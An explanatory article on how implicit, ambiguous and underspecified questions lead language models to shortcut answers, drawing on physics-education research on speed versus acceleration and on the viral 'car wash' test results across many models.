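# Implicit and ambiguous questions in large language models: how wording leads to shortcut answers

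## What is an implicit question, and why can its wording mislead a language model?

An implicit question is a question whose answer depends on something the reader must infer, because the wording does not state it. People ask and answer such questions constantly, mostly without noticing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle many of them well and fail on some that look trivially easy. Here are three:

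- Which of three cars is quickest at getting faster?
- Should someone who wants a clean car walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away?
- Were any mammoths still alive in December?

The car question is about acceleration but never mentions it, so acceleration is its *hidden quantity*. In the car wash question, the car has to be at the car wash. This is a *hidden constraint*, an unstated condition that rules out an otherwise sensible answer. The mammoth question leaves out the year, and most people would take it to mean last December. Each question also contains a *surface cue*, a word or number that suggests an answer by association. A model that follows these cues may compare top speeds, recommend a short walk, and answer that mammoths were alive because they lived through many Decembers.

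### Implicit, ambiguous and underspecified questions

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) presents 2,780 implicit yes-or-no questions and a rule of thumb for identifying them. A question is implicit if writing out the steps needed to answer it requires content words that the question lacks. To answer the question in the title, a reader has to work out when Aristotle lived, when laptops appeared, and whether the two periods overlap. None of those steps is in the question. "Are sharks faster than crabs?" also takes several steps, but they only involve how fast each animal is, which the question already mentions, so it counts as explicit.

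Geva and colleagues also wanted questions with a definite answer, or at least a very likely one. They ruled out "Does chocolate taste better than vanilla?" but accepted a question about whether wood conducts electricity, where the answer is generally no even though damp wood might. So a question can be implicit without being ambiguous. The Aristotle question has one sensible reading and one answer, though the reader has to work that answer out. The car wash question is similar. Somebody could walk over to look at the queue, but that is an exception, like damp wood, and the ordinary answer is to drive.

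An *ambiguous question* has wording that allows two or more readings with different answers. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, give the example of a Google user who wanted to know when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. The wording looks clear until one checks the facts. More than half of the search queries in their sample had more than one defensible answer.

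An *underspecified question* leaves out a detail needed to determine the answer. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, give the example of asking a voice assistant for "the capital" without naming a country. *LHAW* (2026), a paper on long tasks for AI agents, calls a request ambiguous if each reading leads to a complete answer, and underspecified if nobody can complete it without more information. In practice, researchers draw the line between the two in different places. Huang and colleagues classify a question about "the Giants", who could be a football or a baseball team, as underspecified, while Min and colleagues count a missing season number as ambiguity.

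A question may also contain a *false presupposition*, an untrue assumption. The title of *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) is an example. No linguist invented the lightbulb, so a good reply has to reject the premise.

These distinctions determine what a good reply looks like. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models hold back from answering when they should. Under its grading rules, a model does well on an ambiguous question if it acknowledges the uncertainty, and it may then answer each reading. On an underspecified question, it can ask for the missing detail or offer several perspectives. A single confident answer fails in both cases. These rules would give the wrong result for the Aristotle question, where "it depends what you mean" would be a poor answer.

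The mammoth question is hard to classify. Its wording is underspecified, since it could refer to December of any year, but in ordinary conversation its meaning is close to definite. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, treats last December as the plain human reading. Whether a question is missing information depends on what the listener can be expected to fill in.

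### How people fill the gaps

Speakers save effort by leaving out details that they trust their listeners to fill in from *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that the two share. *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) describes this as a division of labor between speaker and listener. The philosopher Paul Grice brought the term "common ground" into the study of language use in lectures in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. Robert Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) tied it to presupposition, which he describes as taking something for granted as shared background, or at least acting as if one did.

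Common ground requires more than two people happening to share a belief. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. Their plan is common ground only if each expects the meeting and believes that both of them expect it. Someone who types the car wash question into a chatbot relies on the same sort of mutual expectation. The user does not mention that the car is at home because any human listener would assume so and would know that the user assumed it too.

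Language models can supply missing information in some cases. Ellinger and Groh gave five models a short context and then the question "Why can it fly?" If the context mentioned a helicopter and a drum, "it" could only mean the helicopter, and every model handled such cases correctly more than 90% of the time in all five languages tested. When an owl was added, "it" could mean either the owl or the helicopter, and the models tended to pick one or cover every possibility, when hedging or asking would have been better. These contexts were simple, though, and named the candidates just one line before the question.

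Some evidence also suggests that models and people fill in unstated information to different degrees. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, had two models list what one could infer from 30 sentences and asked people to judge the lists. People accepted most of the models' inferences and added many more. The models were more cautious than people with sentences about social situations, but less cautious with short factual ones. A study of 30 sentences and two older models is weak evidence about current systems, but it gives a reason to doubt that a user and a chatbot assume the same background.

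### The frame problem

Common ground explains why speakers can omit so much, but not how a listener picks out the one fact that matters from everything they know. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a version of this problem in artificial intelligence, called the *frame problem*.

Their version was a narrow problem in logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates with two rules: painting an object changes its color, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, anyone would conclude that it is blue and in the garden. But the rules prove only that it is in the garden, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its color. One can add a rule for every such non-effect, but 100 actions and 100 properties would require nearly 10,000 extra rules, almost all of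 them too obvious to mention. Logicians have since found workable ways to state a general default that things stay as they are, and the encyclopedia regards the technical problem as more or less solved.

Philosophers including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor used the name for the wider question of how a reasoner knows which facts are relevant. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the position of the cup changes, and so does that of any spoon in it, but the temperature of the room does not. Which facts are relevant depends on the robot's task. It needs to know that the cup can now be filled if it is making tea, or that the shelf underneath is clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. Giving the robot a list of relevant facts for each context doesn't solve the problem, because it must still recognize which context it is in.

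Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, calls the car wash question a clean modern example of the frame problem. The description fits the wider version of the problem, because the answer depends on where the car is, which the question does not mention. It fits the logical version less well, because that version concerned what an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers in the debate also had in mind machines that store facts as explicit sentences and search through them, which is not how a language model works. The frame problem is a good name for what makes such questions hard, but it does not explain what happens inside a model that gets one wrong.

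### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far, including the user's question, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the likely tokens, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

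If a model's probabilities are open to inspection, researchers can read its preference directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, put the word "Final:" after the car wash question and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. They report the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

log-odds = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

If a model gives "walk" a probability of 0.8 and "drive" 0.1, the log-odds of "walk" over "drive" are log 8, or about 2.1 with natural logarithms. Zero means the model has no preference, and a negative number means it favors driving.

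This procedure doesn't require a model to work out where the car is before it writes "walk". It writes "walk" if the wording makes that the most likely next word. The calculation behind each token can be complex and may take the car into account, but there is no separate stage at which the model must list the conditions for success.

This changes somewhat in a *reasoning mode*, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps become part of the text, so they affect every later token. In Jo's trials, one prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 write down the task before recommending anything. The stated task was getting the car to the car wash in all 17 runs that ended with the right advice, and getting the person there in the three that ended with advice to walk. This pattern is what we would expect from token-by-token generation, but twenty runs of one model on one question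 are weak evidence, and whatever inclined the model toward driving may also have shaped the task statement.

The same dependence can do harm, because an early mistake also becomes part of the text. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, read 240 responses in which two models had supported false claims. The written reasoning expressed some doubt in 57% of them. In most of those cases, the model made a minor error while assembling evidence, then built on it until it reached a confident wrong conclusion. Across all the models they tested, reasoning raised accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

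### Shortcuts

The usual explanation for why the wording makes "walk" a likely answer is that the model uses a *shortcut*, a rule that goes straight from a surface cue to an answer and works on most similar questions but not on this one. For most errands, a distance of 50 meters is enough to decide between walking and driving.

The idea is older than chatbots. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases from across machine learning, such as image classifiers that recognized cows on grass but failed on cows at the beach. It also describes a toy example in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes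 switched places, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned their location and ignored their shape.

Testing on more pictures with the old layout could not have exposed this, because a rule based on shape and a rule based on location give the same answers on all of them. Telling the rules apart requires a picture on which their answers differ. Geirhos and colleagues compare the network to a pupil who learns the textbook by rote and gets a good mark on a multiple-choice exam.

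Applying the idea to a chatbot takes some caution. The star-and-moon network learned one task from pictures the researchers designed, but it is hard to say what a large language model learned about errands, or from which texts. The case that a language model uses a shortcut rests on its behavior. Jo sorted the failed car wash answers and found that about 70% treated the question purely as a matter of distance. Roughly another 10% acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking, which is harder to explain by a shortcut that ignores the car.

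### Is the model wrong, and is a right answer enough?

Research on this subject repeatedly asks whether an answer that looks wrong is the fault of the model or of the question's wording. Huang and colleagues make a good case that wording explains a fair share of apparent failures. They ran an automatic classifier on four standard question sets, and it labeled between 16% and 53% of the questions in each set underspecified. They then had a model rewrite those questions to fill in the missing details. On a set of real Google queries, GPT-4o's score for matching the reference answers rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The rewriting model could see the reference answers, so this gain is the most that clearer wording could achieve. The classifier was also right on only 77% of the questions that an expert checked.

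Their examples are perhaps more persuasive than the averages. Asked for the richest club in the championship, GPT-4o answered Leicester City, but the reference answer was Manchester City. The correct answer depends on the competition, the year and the meaning of "richest". Another question asked who wrote the "Wedding March", also known as "Here Comes the Bride". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Wagner and was marked wrong because the reference answer was Mendelssohn. The question had confused Mendelssohn's "Wedding March" with Wagner's "Here Comes the Bride", so the model's answer was at least as good as the reference answer.

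A right answer may not show that the model made the right inference. Li and colleagues point out that a model will answer "drive" if it recognizes that the car must be at the car wash, but also if it treats driving as the safe reply to any walk-or-drive question. Changing the errand can distinguish these cases. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk, so a model that still recommends driving was probably not responding to the constraint in the original question.

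A *minimal pair* is two versions of a question that differ by one small edit that changes the correct answer. For instance, replacing a couch with a lamp can turn a load that needs a vehicle into one a person can carry. Researchers can use such pairs to measure *selectivity*, which is how much more often a model acts on a hidden constraint when it applies than when it does not. A model that always recommends driving would score 100% on car wash questions but have a selectivity of zero. Its error is *over-activation*, acting as if a constraint applied when it does not. The opposite error is *under-activation*, missing a constraint that does apply, such as by advising someone to walk to the car wash to wash their car. The original car wash question can reveal only under-activation.

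## What happens when a question about acceleration is worded in terms of speed?

The question about which of three cars is quickest at getting faster uses words about speed to ask about acceleration. Many everyday questions do the same, such as which car "picks up speed fastest". Someone who responds only to the word "fast" may choose a car that is not accelerating.

### Speed, gain in speed and acceleration

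An object's *speed* is the distance it covers per unit of time. Its *gain in speed* over some period, written Δv, is its speed at the end minus its speed at the beginning. Its *acceleration* is that gain divided by the length of the period, Δt:

a = Δv / Δt

Strictly, v stands for velocity, which is speed together with direction, so a car that rounds a bend at a steady speed is also accelerating. On a straight road with every car moving forward, speed is enough. Suppose that three cars are on such a road:

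| Car | What it does | Highest speed | Gain in speed | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goes from 0 to 100 km/h in 10 seconds | 100 km/h | 100 km/h | 2.8 m/s² |
| B | Goes from 20 to 50 km/h in 2 seconds | 50 km/h | 30 km/h | 4.2 m/s² |
| C | Holds a steady 120 km/h | 120 km/h | 0 | 0 |

Car B gains 30 km/h, or 8.3 meters per second, in two seconds, so its acceleration is 4.2 m/s². The cars are easier to compare in km/h per second. Every second, car B gains 15 km/h, car A gains 10 km/h, and car C gains nothing.

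The fastest car is therefore C, the car that gained the most speed is A, and the car that picked up speed fastest is B. In everyday cases, these answers seldom differ. A sports car usually beats a delivery van on both top speed and acceleration, so comparing top speeds also gives the right answer about acceleration. The same difficulty arises with the stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues, where a rule based on location worked until the shapes changed places.

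A model that answered "C" when asked which car picked up speed fastest could be taking a shortcut from "fastest" to the highest speed. It could also be choosing the largest number in the question, which is 120. Giving car C's speed as 33 meters per second would help separate these explanations, because C would still be the fastest car but would no longer have the largest number. The three-car example is invented, so it shows how the mistake could happen but not how often any model makes it.

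The accelerations in the table are also averages. Car A could have reached 40 km/h in its first two seconds and still taken ten seconds to reach 100. It would then have gained 20 km/h per second in those two seconds, which is more than car B's average. A reader who answers "B" is also assuming that the question is about the whole of each stated period. This is natural when no other figures are given, but the reader still has to supply it.

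### Which wordings settle the quantity?

"Fast" describes the rate of whatever it is attached to. In "the fastest car", that is the rate at which the car covers ground, which is its speed. In "picked up speed fastest", it is the rate at which the speed grows, which is acceleration. Grammar can settle the quantity even if the question never names it:

| Wording | What it asks about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
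| Which car is fastest? | Speed | C |
| Which car gained the most speed? | Gain in speed | A |
| Which car picked up speed fastest? | Acceleration | B |
| Which car is quickest at getting faster? | Acceleration | B |
| Which car's speed changed fastest? | Acceleration, including braking | B |
| Which car sped up the most? | Gain in speed or acceleration | A or B |
| Which car is quickest? | Speed or acceleration | C or B |
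| Which car took the least time to get to 50 km/h? | Time, from an unstated starting speed | Open |

"Picked up speed fastest" and "quickest at getting faster" don't name acceleration, but each has only one sensible reading, so the reply should just be B. "Sped up the most" is ambiguous because it could mean the largest gain in speed (A) or the greatest acceleration (B). A good reply would give both answers, and the test should not mark either one wrong.

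"Quickest" is ambiguous for a different reason. Car enthusiasts often use "quick" for acceleration and "fast" for top speed, but many other people use the words interchangeably. Context may settle the meaning. The word refers to acceleration if the speaker wants to join a highway from a short ramp, and to speed if the speaker is wondering which driver will get a speeding ticket.

The cars started at different speeds, so the question about reaching 50 km/h is less precise than its number makes it look. Car A started from a standstill and took five seconds, if it accelerated steadily. Car B took two seconds but started at 20 km/h, and car C was above 50 km/h throughout. It would be fairer to time both A and B from 20 to 50 km/h, which takes A three seconds and B two.

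Small changes in wording can matter even when each wording seems to specify the quantity. Suppose a fourth car, D, brakes from 60 km/h to a stop in three seconds. It loses 20 km/h every second, so its speed changes faster than car B's, but it doesn't pick up any speed. Physicists would say that car D has a negative acceleration, the largest of the four in magnitude, but many people would say that it isn't accelerating.

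### How people confuse speed with acceleration

People make mistakes of this kind too, and physics education researchers have studied them for decades. Trowbridge and McDermott (1981), in *Investigation of student understanding of the concept of acceleration in one dimension*, interviewed students from a range of introductory physics courses at the University of Washington. The students watched two objects moving at the same time and compared their accelerations. To count as understanding acceleration, they had to apply the ratio Δv/Δt to the motions they watched, which is harder than reciting the formula.

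In a history of the group's work, McDermott (2010) writes that the difference between a change in velocity and the rate of that change "escapes many students". With the three cars, these students would have trouble telling A's achievement from B's. In one exercise the group developed to teach the difference, a ball rolls down a slope beside a moving belt. When the ball and a mark on the belt appear to move together, the ball has reached the belt's speed, and students use a stopwatch to measure how long that took. They repeat this at different belt speeds and plot velocity against time. The steepness of the line is the acceleration.

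Some of the students had an even more basic difficulty telling speed from position. In one task that McDermott describes, ball A rolls at a steady speed while ball B starts from rest further ahead and speeds up. Ball A overtakes ball B, and then ball B overtakes ball A. The interviewer asks whether the balls ever have the same speed. Students often picked the moments when one ball passed the other, but at those moments the balls have the same position and different speeds.

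The right method is to watch the gap between the balls. The gap changes at a rate equal to the difference between their speeds, so it holds steady for an instant when the speeds are equal. In a second version of the task, the balls never pass each other, and many students concluded that their speeds were never equal. Some made the same mistake even in an everyday case, saying that two cars have the same speed at the moment when one passes the other on the road.

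*Review of Literature*, a dissertation chapter, gives rough error rates for a similar task from 1980. Before instruction, about half of a group of practicing teachers confused position with speed and chose the passing points, as did about a quarter of students in general or calculus-based physics courses. Ordinary physics teaching reduced the error modestly, while teaching that linked the concepts to what students could see reduced it dramatically. These rates don't measure how often people confuse speed with acceleration, but they show that educated adults can mistake a quantity for its rate of change even while watching the motion.

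The best-known test for confusion between speed and acceleration is the Force Concept Inventory, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday motion and force. In *Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) describe writing the wrong options to match common-sense beliefs, so that a student's errors would be informative. They label certain wrong answers "velocity-acceleration undiscriminated", but say "misconception" isn't really the right word here, because the ordinary idea of motion is "vague and undifferentiated" and people often use "velocity" and "acceleration" interchangeably.

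According to Hestenes and colleagues, most physics professors at first thought the questions were too trivial to be informative, but then their own students did badly on them. Among 612 students in ordinary high-school physics classes in Arizona, the average score was 27% before the course and 48% after it. Those scores cover the whole test, and only a couple of its questions address velocity and acceleration. The test's designers also warn against giving much weight to any single question.

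More recent data have the same limitation. Chrysostomou, Cornell and Naylor (2024), in *Dominant misconceptions and alluvial flows between Engineering and Physical Science students*, analyzed answers that first-year students at the University of Johannesburg gave in 2022. One question in the current version of the test has one wrong option that suggests confusion of velocity with acceleration and three that suggest confusion of position with velocity. Before the course, the most popular wrong option drew 46% of the wrong answers from engineering students and 40% from physical science students. If students had guessed at random among the four wrong options, the most popular would have drawn a little over 25%, so the errors cluster. But the published percentages don't show which wrong option was most popular, and it may have been one of the three about position.

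Another test, the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, shows more clearly what the mistake looks like. In five of its questions, students choose the graph that shows a toy car's acceleration. Smith and Wittmann (2007), in *Applying a resources framework to analysis*, worked out which graphs a student would choose if they treated acceleration as proportional to velocity (a ∝ v). These graphs have the same shape as the car's velocity graph. For a car moving to the right at a steady speed, the correct graph is a flat line at zero, but this student would choose a flat line above zero. For a car speeding up steadily to the right, the correct graph is a flat line above zero, but this student would choose a rising line.

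The most common student answers matched this pattern on four of the five questions. On the other, about a car that moves right while slowing down, the most common choice looked almost the same as the predicted graph, and Smith and Wittmann suspect that students had trouble with plus and minus signs. Their comparison lists only the most common answer to each question, so it doesn't show how many students followed the pattern from one question to the next.

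The same test asks about a coin tossed straight up. Ignoring air resistance, gravity gives the coin the same downward acceleration throughout its flight, including at the top, where it is momentarily still. In the most common set of answers, the acceleration pointed up and shrank as the coin rose, was zero at the top, and pointed down and grew as the coin fell, which accurately describes the coin's velocity. A student who chose a constant downward acceleration on the way up and down, but zero at the top, would get two of the three questions right. Smith and Wittmann agree with the test's designers that this student should get no credit, because the student still has a basic misunderstanding of what happens when the coin turns around.

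People can also confuse acceleration with the total gain in speed. Smith and Wittmann discuss a sled that starts from rest and slides down an icy hill. Without friction, its speed at the bottom depends on the hill's height, not its steepness. From a height of 5 meters, the sled reaches about 9.9 meters per second on any straight slope, but this takes about 2.0 seconds on a 30-degree slope and 5.8 seconds on a 10-degree slope. The steeper hill therefore gives a larger acceleration but the same gain in speed. Smith and Wittmann suggest that students who expect a steeper hill to produce a higher final speed may be drawing on memories of sledding, since steep hills get a rider to high speed sooner.

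Singh and Schunn (2016), in *Connecting Three Pivotal Concepts in K-12 Science State Standards*, review research that found this mix-up among honors students as well. They link it to the belief that the net force on an object is proportional to its velocity, when under Newton's second law it is proportional to acceleration. In one study they describe, students were asked about a juggler's six identical balls, all at the same height but moving in different directions. About half said that the forces on the balls were different, although gravity pulls equally on all six.

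Singh and Schunn report that many students use Newton's laws correctly in one context and abandon them in another, even after studying the subject. So someone who answers a question about acceleration incorrectly may know the concept but not think of it because of the particular wording or situation.

That possibility matters for language models, which researchers now also give physics concept tests. A model may be able to define acceleration correctly and still respond to the word "fast". It also learned from text written by people, many of whom use the vocabulary of motion loosely, so it may have picked up some of their confusion. This is plausible, but the classroom studies show only that the mistake comes naturally to people, not whether models make it for the same reason.

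### A level and its rate of change

Confusing position with speed and confusing speed with acceleration are versions of the same mistake, which is to answer a question about how quickly something is changing by looking at its current value. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman studied a closely related mistake in 2009, confusing a *stock* with its *flow*. A stock is an amount that builds up or drains away, such as the water in a bath. A flow is the rate at which something adds to or takes from that amount, such as how fast water comes through the tap.

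Suppose that an empty shop opens at noon. For the first ten minutes, 30 people enter and 10 leave each minute. For the next ten minutes, 15 enter and 10 leave. The entrance is busiest in the first period, but the shop is fullest at the end of the second:

- After 10 minutes: 10 × (30 − 10) = 200 people inside
- After 20 minutes: 200 + 10 × (15 − 10) = 250 people inside

When fewer people started coming in, the shop kept filling, only more slowly, because arrivals still outnumbered departures. It is tempting to say that the shop began to empty at that point. It is fullest when arrivals equal departures and are about to fall below them. The same reasoning applies to the task with the rolling balls, where the gap stops changing when the two speeds match.

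Speed is like a stock, and acceleration is like the flow that changes it. Car C has the highest speed but is not accelerating. Many ordinary questions have the same structure as the one about the cars. "Which town is growing fastest?" is about a rate of change, and the largest town may be shrinking. "Whose debt is rising fastest?" may have a different answer from "Who owes most?", and a government that halves its deficit is still adding to its debt. Unlike the question about the cars, "growing fastest" is also ambiguous, because it could mean gaining the most residents or growing by the largest percentage. A town of 1,000 that gains 100 people has grown by 10%, while a city of a million that gains 5,000 has grown by 0.5%.

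### QuaRel and QuaRTz

*LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* (Lian and Forbus, 2025) describes two 2019 collections of everyday questions about how one quantity affects another. *QuaRel* has 2,771 multiple-choice questions written as short stories, each with a formal version of its meaning. The stories vary, but the relationships behind them come from a fixed list. *QuaRTz* has 3,864 questions written by crowd workers, and their relationships are not limited to a list. Each question comes with labels for the properties it compares and a sentence of general knowledge that should help answer it.

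One QuaRTz question asks what happens to the air quality in Mona's city when the city begins producing more pollutants. The options are "increases" and "decreases", and the accompanying sentence is "More pollutants mean poorer air quality." The question names both quantities, so the reader only has to supply the direction of the relationship.

Another example is closer to the question about the cars. As Cindy swims closer to the surface of the ocean, "it got lighter", and the reader has to choose whether it also got warmer or cooler. The question doesn't name temperature or any other quantity, so the reader has to infer temperature from "warmer" and some other quantity from "lighter". Many readers would take "lighter" to mean that there was more daylight, but the accompanying sentence is about the density of water, which suggests that the intended meaning was "less dense".

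Either reading leads to "warmer", so the question is fair, but you can't tell from a correct answer which quantity the reader had in mind. Someone who knows that the sea is warmer near the top would get it right without considering light or density, and someone who guessed between the two options would be right half the time. These datasets cover the right kind of everyday language, but a high score on them would not establish that a model had identified the hidden quantity.

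### Can a model name the quantity behind the words?

Lian and Forbus tested that step more directly. They gave a system the sentences that accompany the QuaRTz questions, without asking it to answer the questions, and had it list the quantities in each sentence and whether each quantity goes up or down. One sentence links slower-moving particles to a lower temperature and an object that feels cooler. The expected result is that speed and temperature both decrease. The sentence doesn't contain the word "speed", so the system has to infer the decrease in speed from "move more slowly".

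They compared Phi-4, a language model, with Companion Natural Language Understanding (CNLU), a much older kind of program that relies on grammar rules and a large hand-built store of knowledge. They chose Phi-4 because it is fairly small and tends to stick to the requested format, and they gave it instructions and a few worked examples. CNLU's dictionary connects the word "cooler" to a comparison in which one temperature is less than another. CNLU cannot find the quantity if its dictionary has no suitable entry for a word or if it can't parse the sentence.

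Three hybrids also used Phi-4 to help CNLU. In the first, Phi-4 helped extend the dictionary. When CNLU had no suitable entry for "closer", for example, the program looked up "close", then "farther" and "far", and asked Phi-4 whether the quantity it found there, distance, suited the sentence. Run on 282 sentences from the QuaRTz training set, this procedure added 28 entries. In the second hybrid, Phi-4 rewrote each sentence as a plain comparison before CNLU processed it. The third combined both kinds of help.

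The test used 81 other sentences. For each expected quantity, a system got full credit for an exact match, half credit for something close and none otherwise. In one of their examples, a gas is squeezed into a smaller volume and its particles have less space to move. The expected quantities are volume and space. A system that returned "volume" and "size" would score (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 for finding quantities. A separate score measured how often the direction was right for the quantities that a system did find, and an overall score combined the two. The average scores, out of 100, were as follows:

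| System | Quantities found | Direction right, if found | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNLU alone | 16.1 | 90.0 | 11.8 |
| CNLU with extended dictionary | 22.3 | 91.1 | 17.4 |
| CNLU with rewritten sentences | 26.6 | 94.4 | 22.6 |
| CNLU with both | 34.7 | 90.8 | 30.9 |
| Phi-4 alone | 89.9 | 95.2 | 87.9 |

All five systems usually got the direction right once they had found a quantity. They differed almost entirely in how well they found it, and the language model was far better at this than the others. CNLU did poorly on long sentences and on phrases such as "more water" or "less acceleration", in which the comparison is attached to a noun. Phi-4's rewriting helped overall but made some clear sentences worse. For example, it changed "More people need more resources" to "People that are more in number need more resources than people", which lost most of the original meaning.

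Phi-4's score is good evidence that even a small model can usually identify the quantity that everyday wording refers to. The score may somewhat overstate this ability, for two reasons. The method checks whether a system found the expected quantities but doesn't deduct for extra ones. Lian and Forbus also think it very likely that language models have trained on QuaRTz, which had been online for years. Some of Phi-4's lists of quantities were also hard to use. For a sentence about gentle slopes, it combined three effects into the single label "speed-erosion-availability-water".

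One of Phi-4's errors looks like the mistake in the question about the cars. For the sentence "Convection on early Earth was faster and so plate tectonics was faster," Phi-4 gave "convection" as the cause and "speed-plate-tectonics" as the effect. Lian and Forbus expected the cause to be the age of the Earth and the effect to be a rate of events, meaning how often or how quickly plate-tectonic processes took place. They point out that speed usually means distance per unit of time, and that CNLU and the hybrids handled this better. In their view, Phi-4 picked up words that often occur with "faster" without identifying which quantities the sentence was about.

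That may be what happened, but the example is not very convincing. Geologists measure the motion of tectonic plates in centimeters per year, so "speed" is a reasonable reading of "plate tectonics was faster". The expected cause is also debatable. In the sentence, faster convection leads to faster plate tectonics, and the early Earth is only the time when this happened. Phi-4 should have named the rate of convection and not just convection, but a careful human reader might well have given a similar answer. As with the "Wedding March" question, the answer key may be partly at fault.

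Phi-4 also had the advantage of instructions that told it to look for quantities. Someone who asks a chatbot which car picked up speed fastest gives no such instruction, so the model has to identify "fastest" as referring to the change in speed. A model could do very well on Lian and Forbus's task and still compare top speeds when nobody has asked it to name the quantity first.

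## Why do models advise walking to the car wash?

The three-car question is an invented example, but the car wash question is famous, and researchers have tried it on dozens of models. Most of these models strongly favor walking when a place is close by. The need to bring the car makes them more likely to recommend driving, but usually not enough to change the answer.

### A viral question

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted four chat assistants' answers to someone who wants to wash a car, is 50 meters from the car wash, and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, according to Li and colleagues. The question spread quickly, and people changed the distance. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* uses 100 feet, and Jo used 100 meters to match an existing set of tests.

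According to IBM, AI skeptics took the replies as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent. Other people blamed the question. They argued that nobody asks whether to walk or drive when only one can work, so the question suggests that the car is already at the car wash.

### Opper's test of 53 models

Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many AI models through one service, tested the question more systematically. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published the results four days after the Mastodon post. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. Asked once, 11 of the 53 models chose driving. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times:

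| Correct answers out of 10 | Models | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Including Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B |
| 0 | 33 | Including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and every Llama and Mistral model |

The models were about as accurate in the second round as in the first, with 106 correct answers in 530 runs (20%) compared with 21% before. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse, but ten correct answers in a row is a harder standard than one. Ten runs are also too few to show that a model can't answer correctly, which is what Wunderlich suggests about the 33 models at the bottom. A model with a 10% chance of choosing driving on each run would score zero in about 35% of such tests.

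Most of the wrong answers gave the same reasons: the distance is short, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. A few came closer to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which would work only if the car were already there.

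Some of the right answers were reasoned no better than the wrong ones. In the first round, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. In the second round, it gave the same argument in every run but chose walking each time. Scoring only the first answer would have put Sonar in the same group as Claude Opus 4.6.

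Opper has since asked newer models the question, taking one answer from each. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. In another Opper poll, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 chose driving, while Grok 4.3 argued for walking. These later results are harder to interpret because people had by then widely discussed the question and its answer online. A model trained on those discussions could get this question right without being any better at similar ones.

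### How well do people do?

A common reply to the test was that people would fail it too. Wunderlich checked this by having the company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving.

Rapidata reaches people through mobile apps, including games and the language app Duolingo. Users can answer a short survey instead of watching an advertisement. The company screens out people who often give unreliable answers, but respondents gained nothing by answering this question correctly.

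With 10,000 answers, the margin of error from sampling is less than one percentage point, but it's less clear what the answers mean. Someone who wants to get back to a game may tap a button without reading carefully. If everyone who read the question properly chose driving and everyone else guessed, 57% of respondents must have guessed to produce this result. That seems high, so some people probably read the question and chose walking. They may have made the same mistake as the models, or assumed that the car was already at the car wash. Respondents couldn't explain their choice, so nobody knows how common each of these explanations is.

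Trained raters do much better on questions of this kind. In CORE-100, a separate set of questions by Li and colleagues, raters chose the action that respected the hidden constraint in 96.5% of their ratings, although Li and colleagues also used these ratings to decide which questions to keep. People who are paying attention may therefore do considerably better than 71.5%.

Wunderlich also compares the survey with GPT-5's seven correct answers out of ten, and concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person. But each person answered only once. If 71.5% of people always chose driving and the rest always chose walking, the survey would give the same figure, even though no individual's answer would vary as GPT-5's did. The match with GPT-5 also made some readers suspect that respondents had copied their answers from ChatGPT. Copying is unlikely in a survey that takes one tap,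 and ten runs are too few for the match to mean much, since a model that is right half the time gets at least seven right in 17% of such tests.

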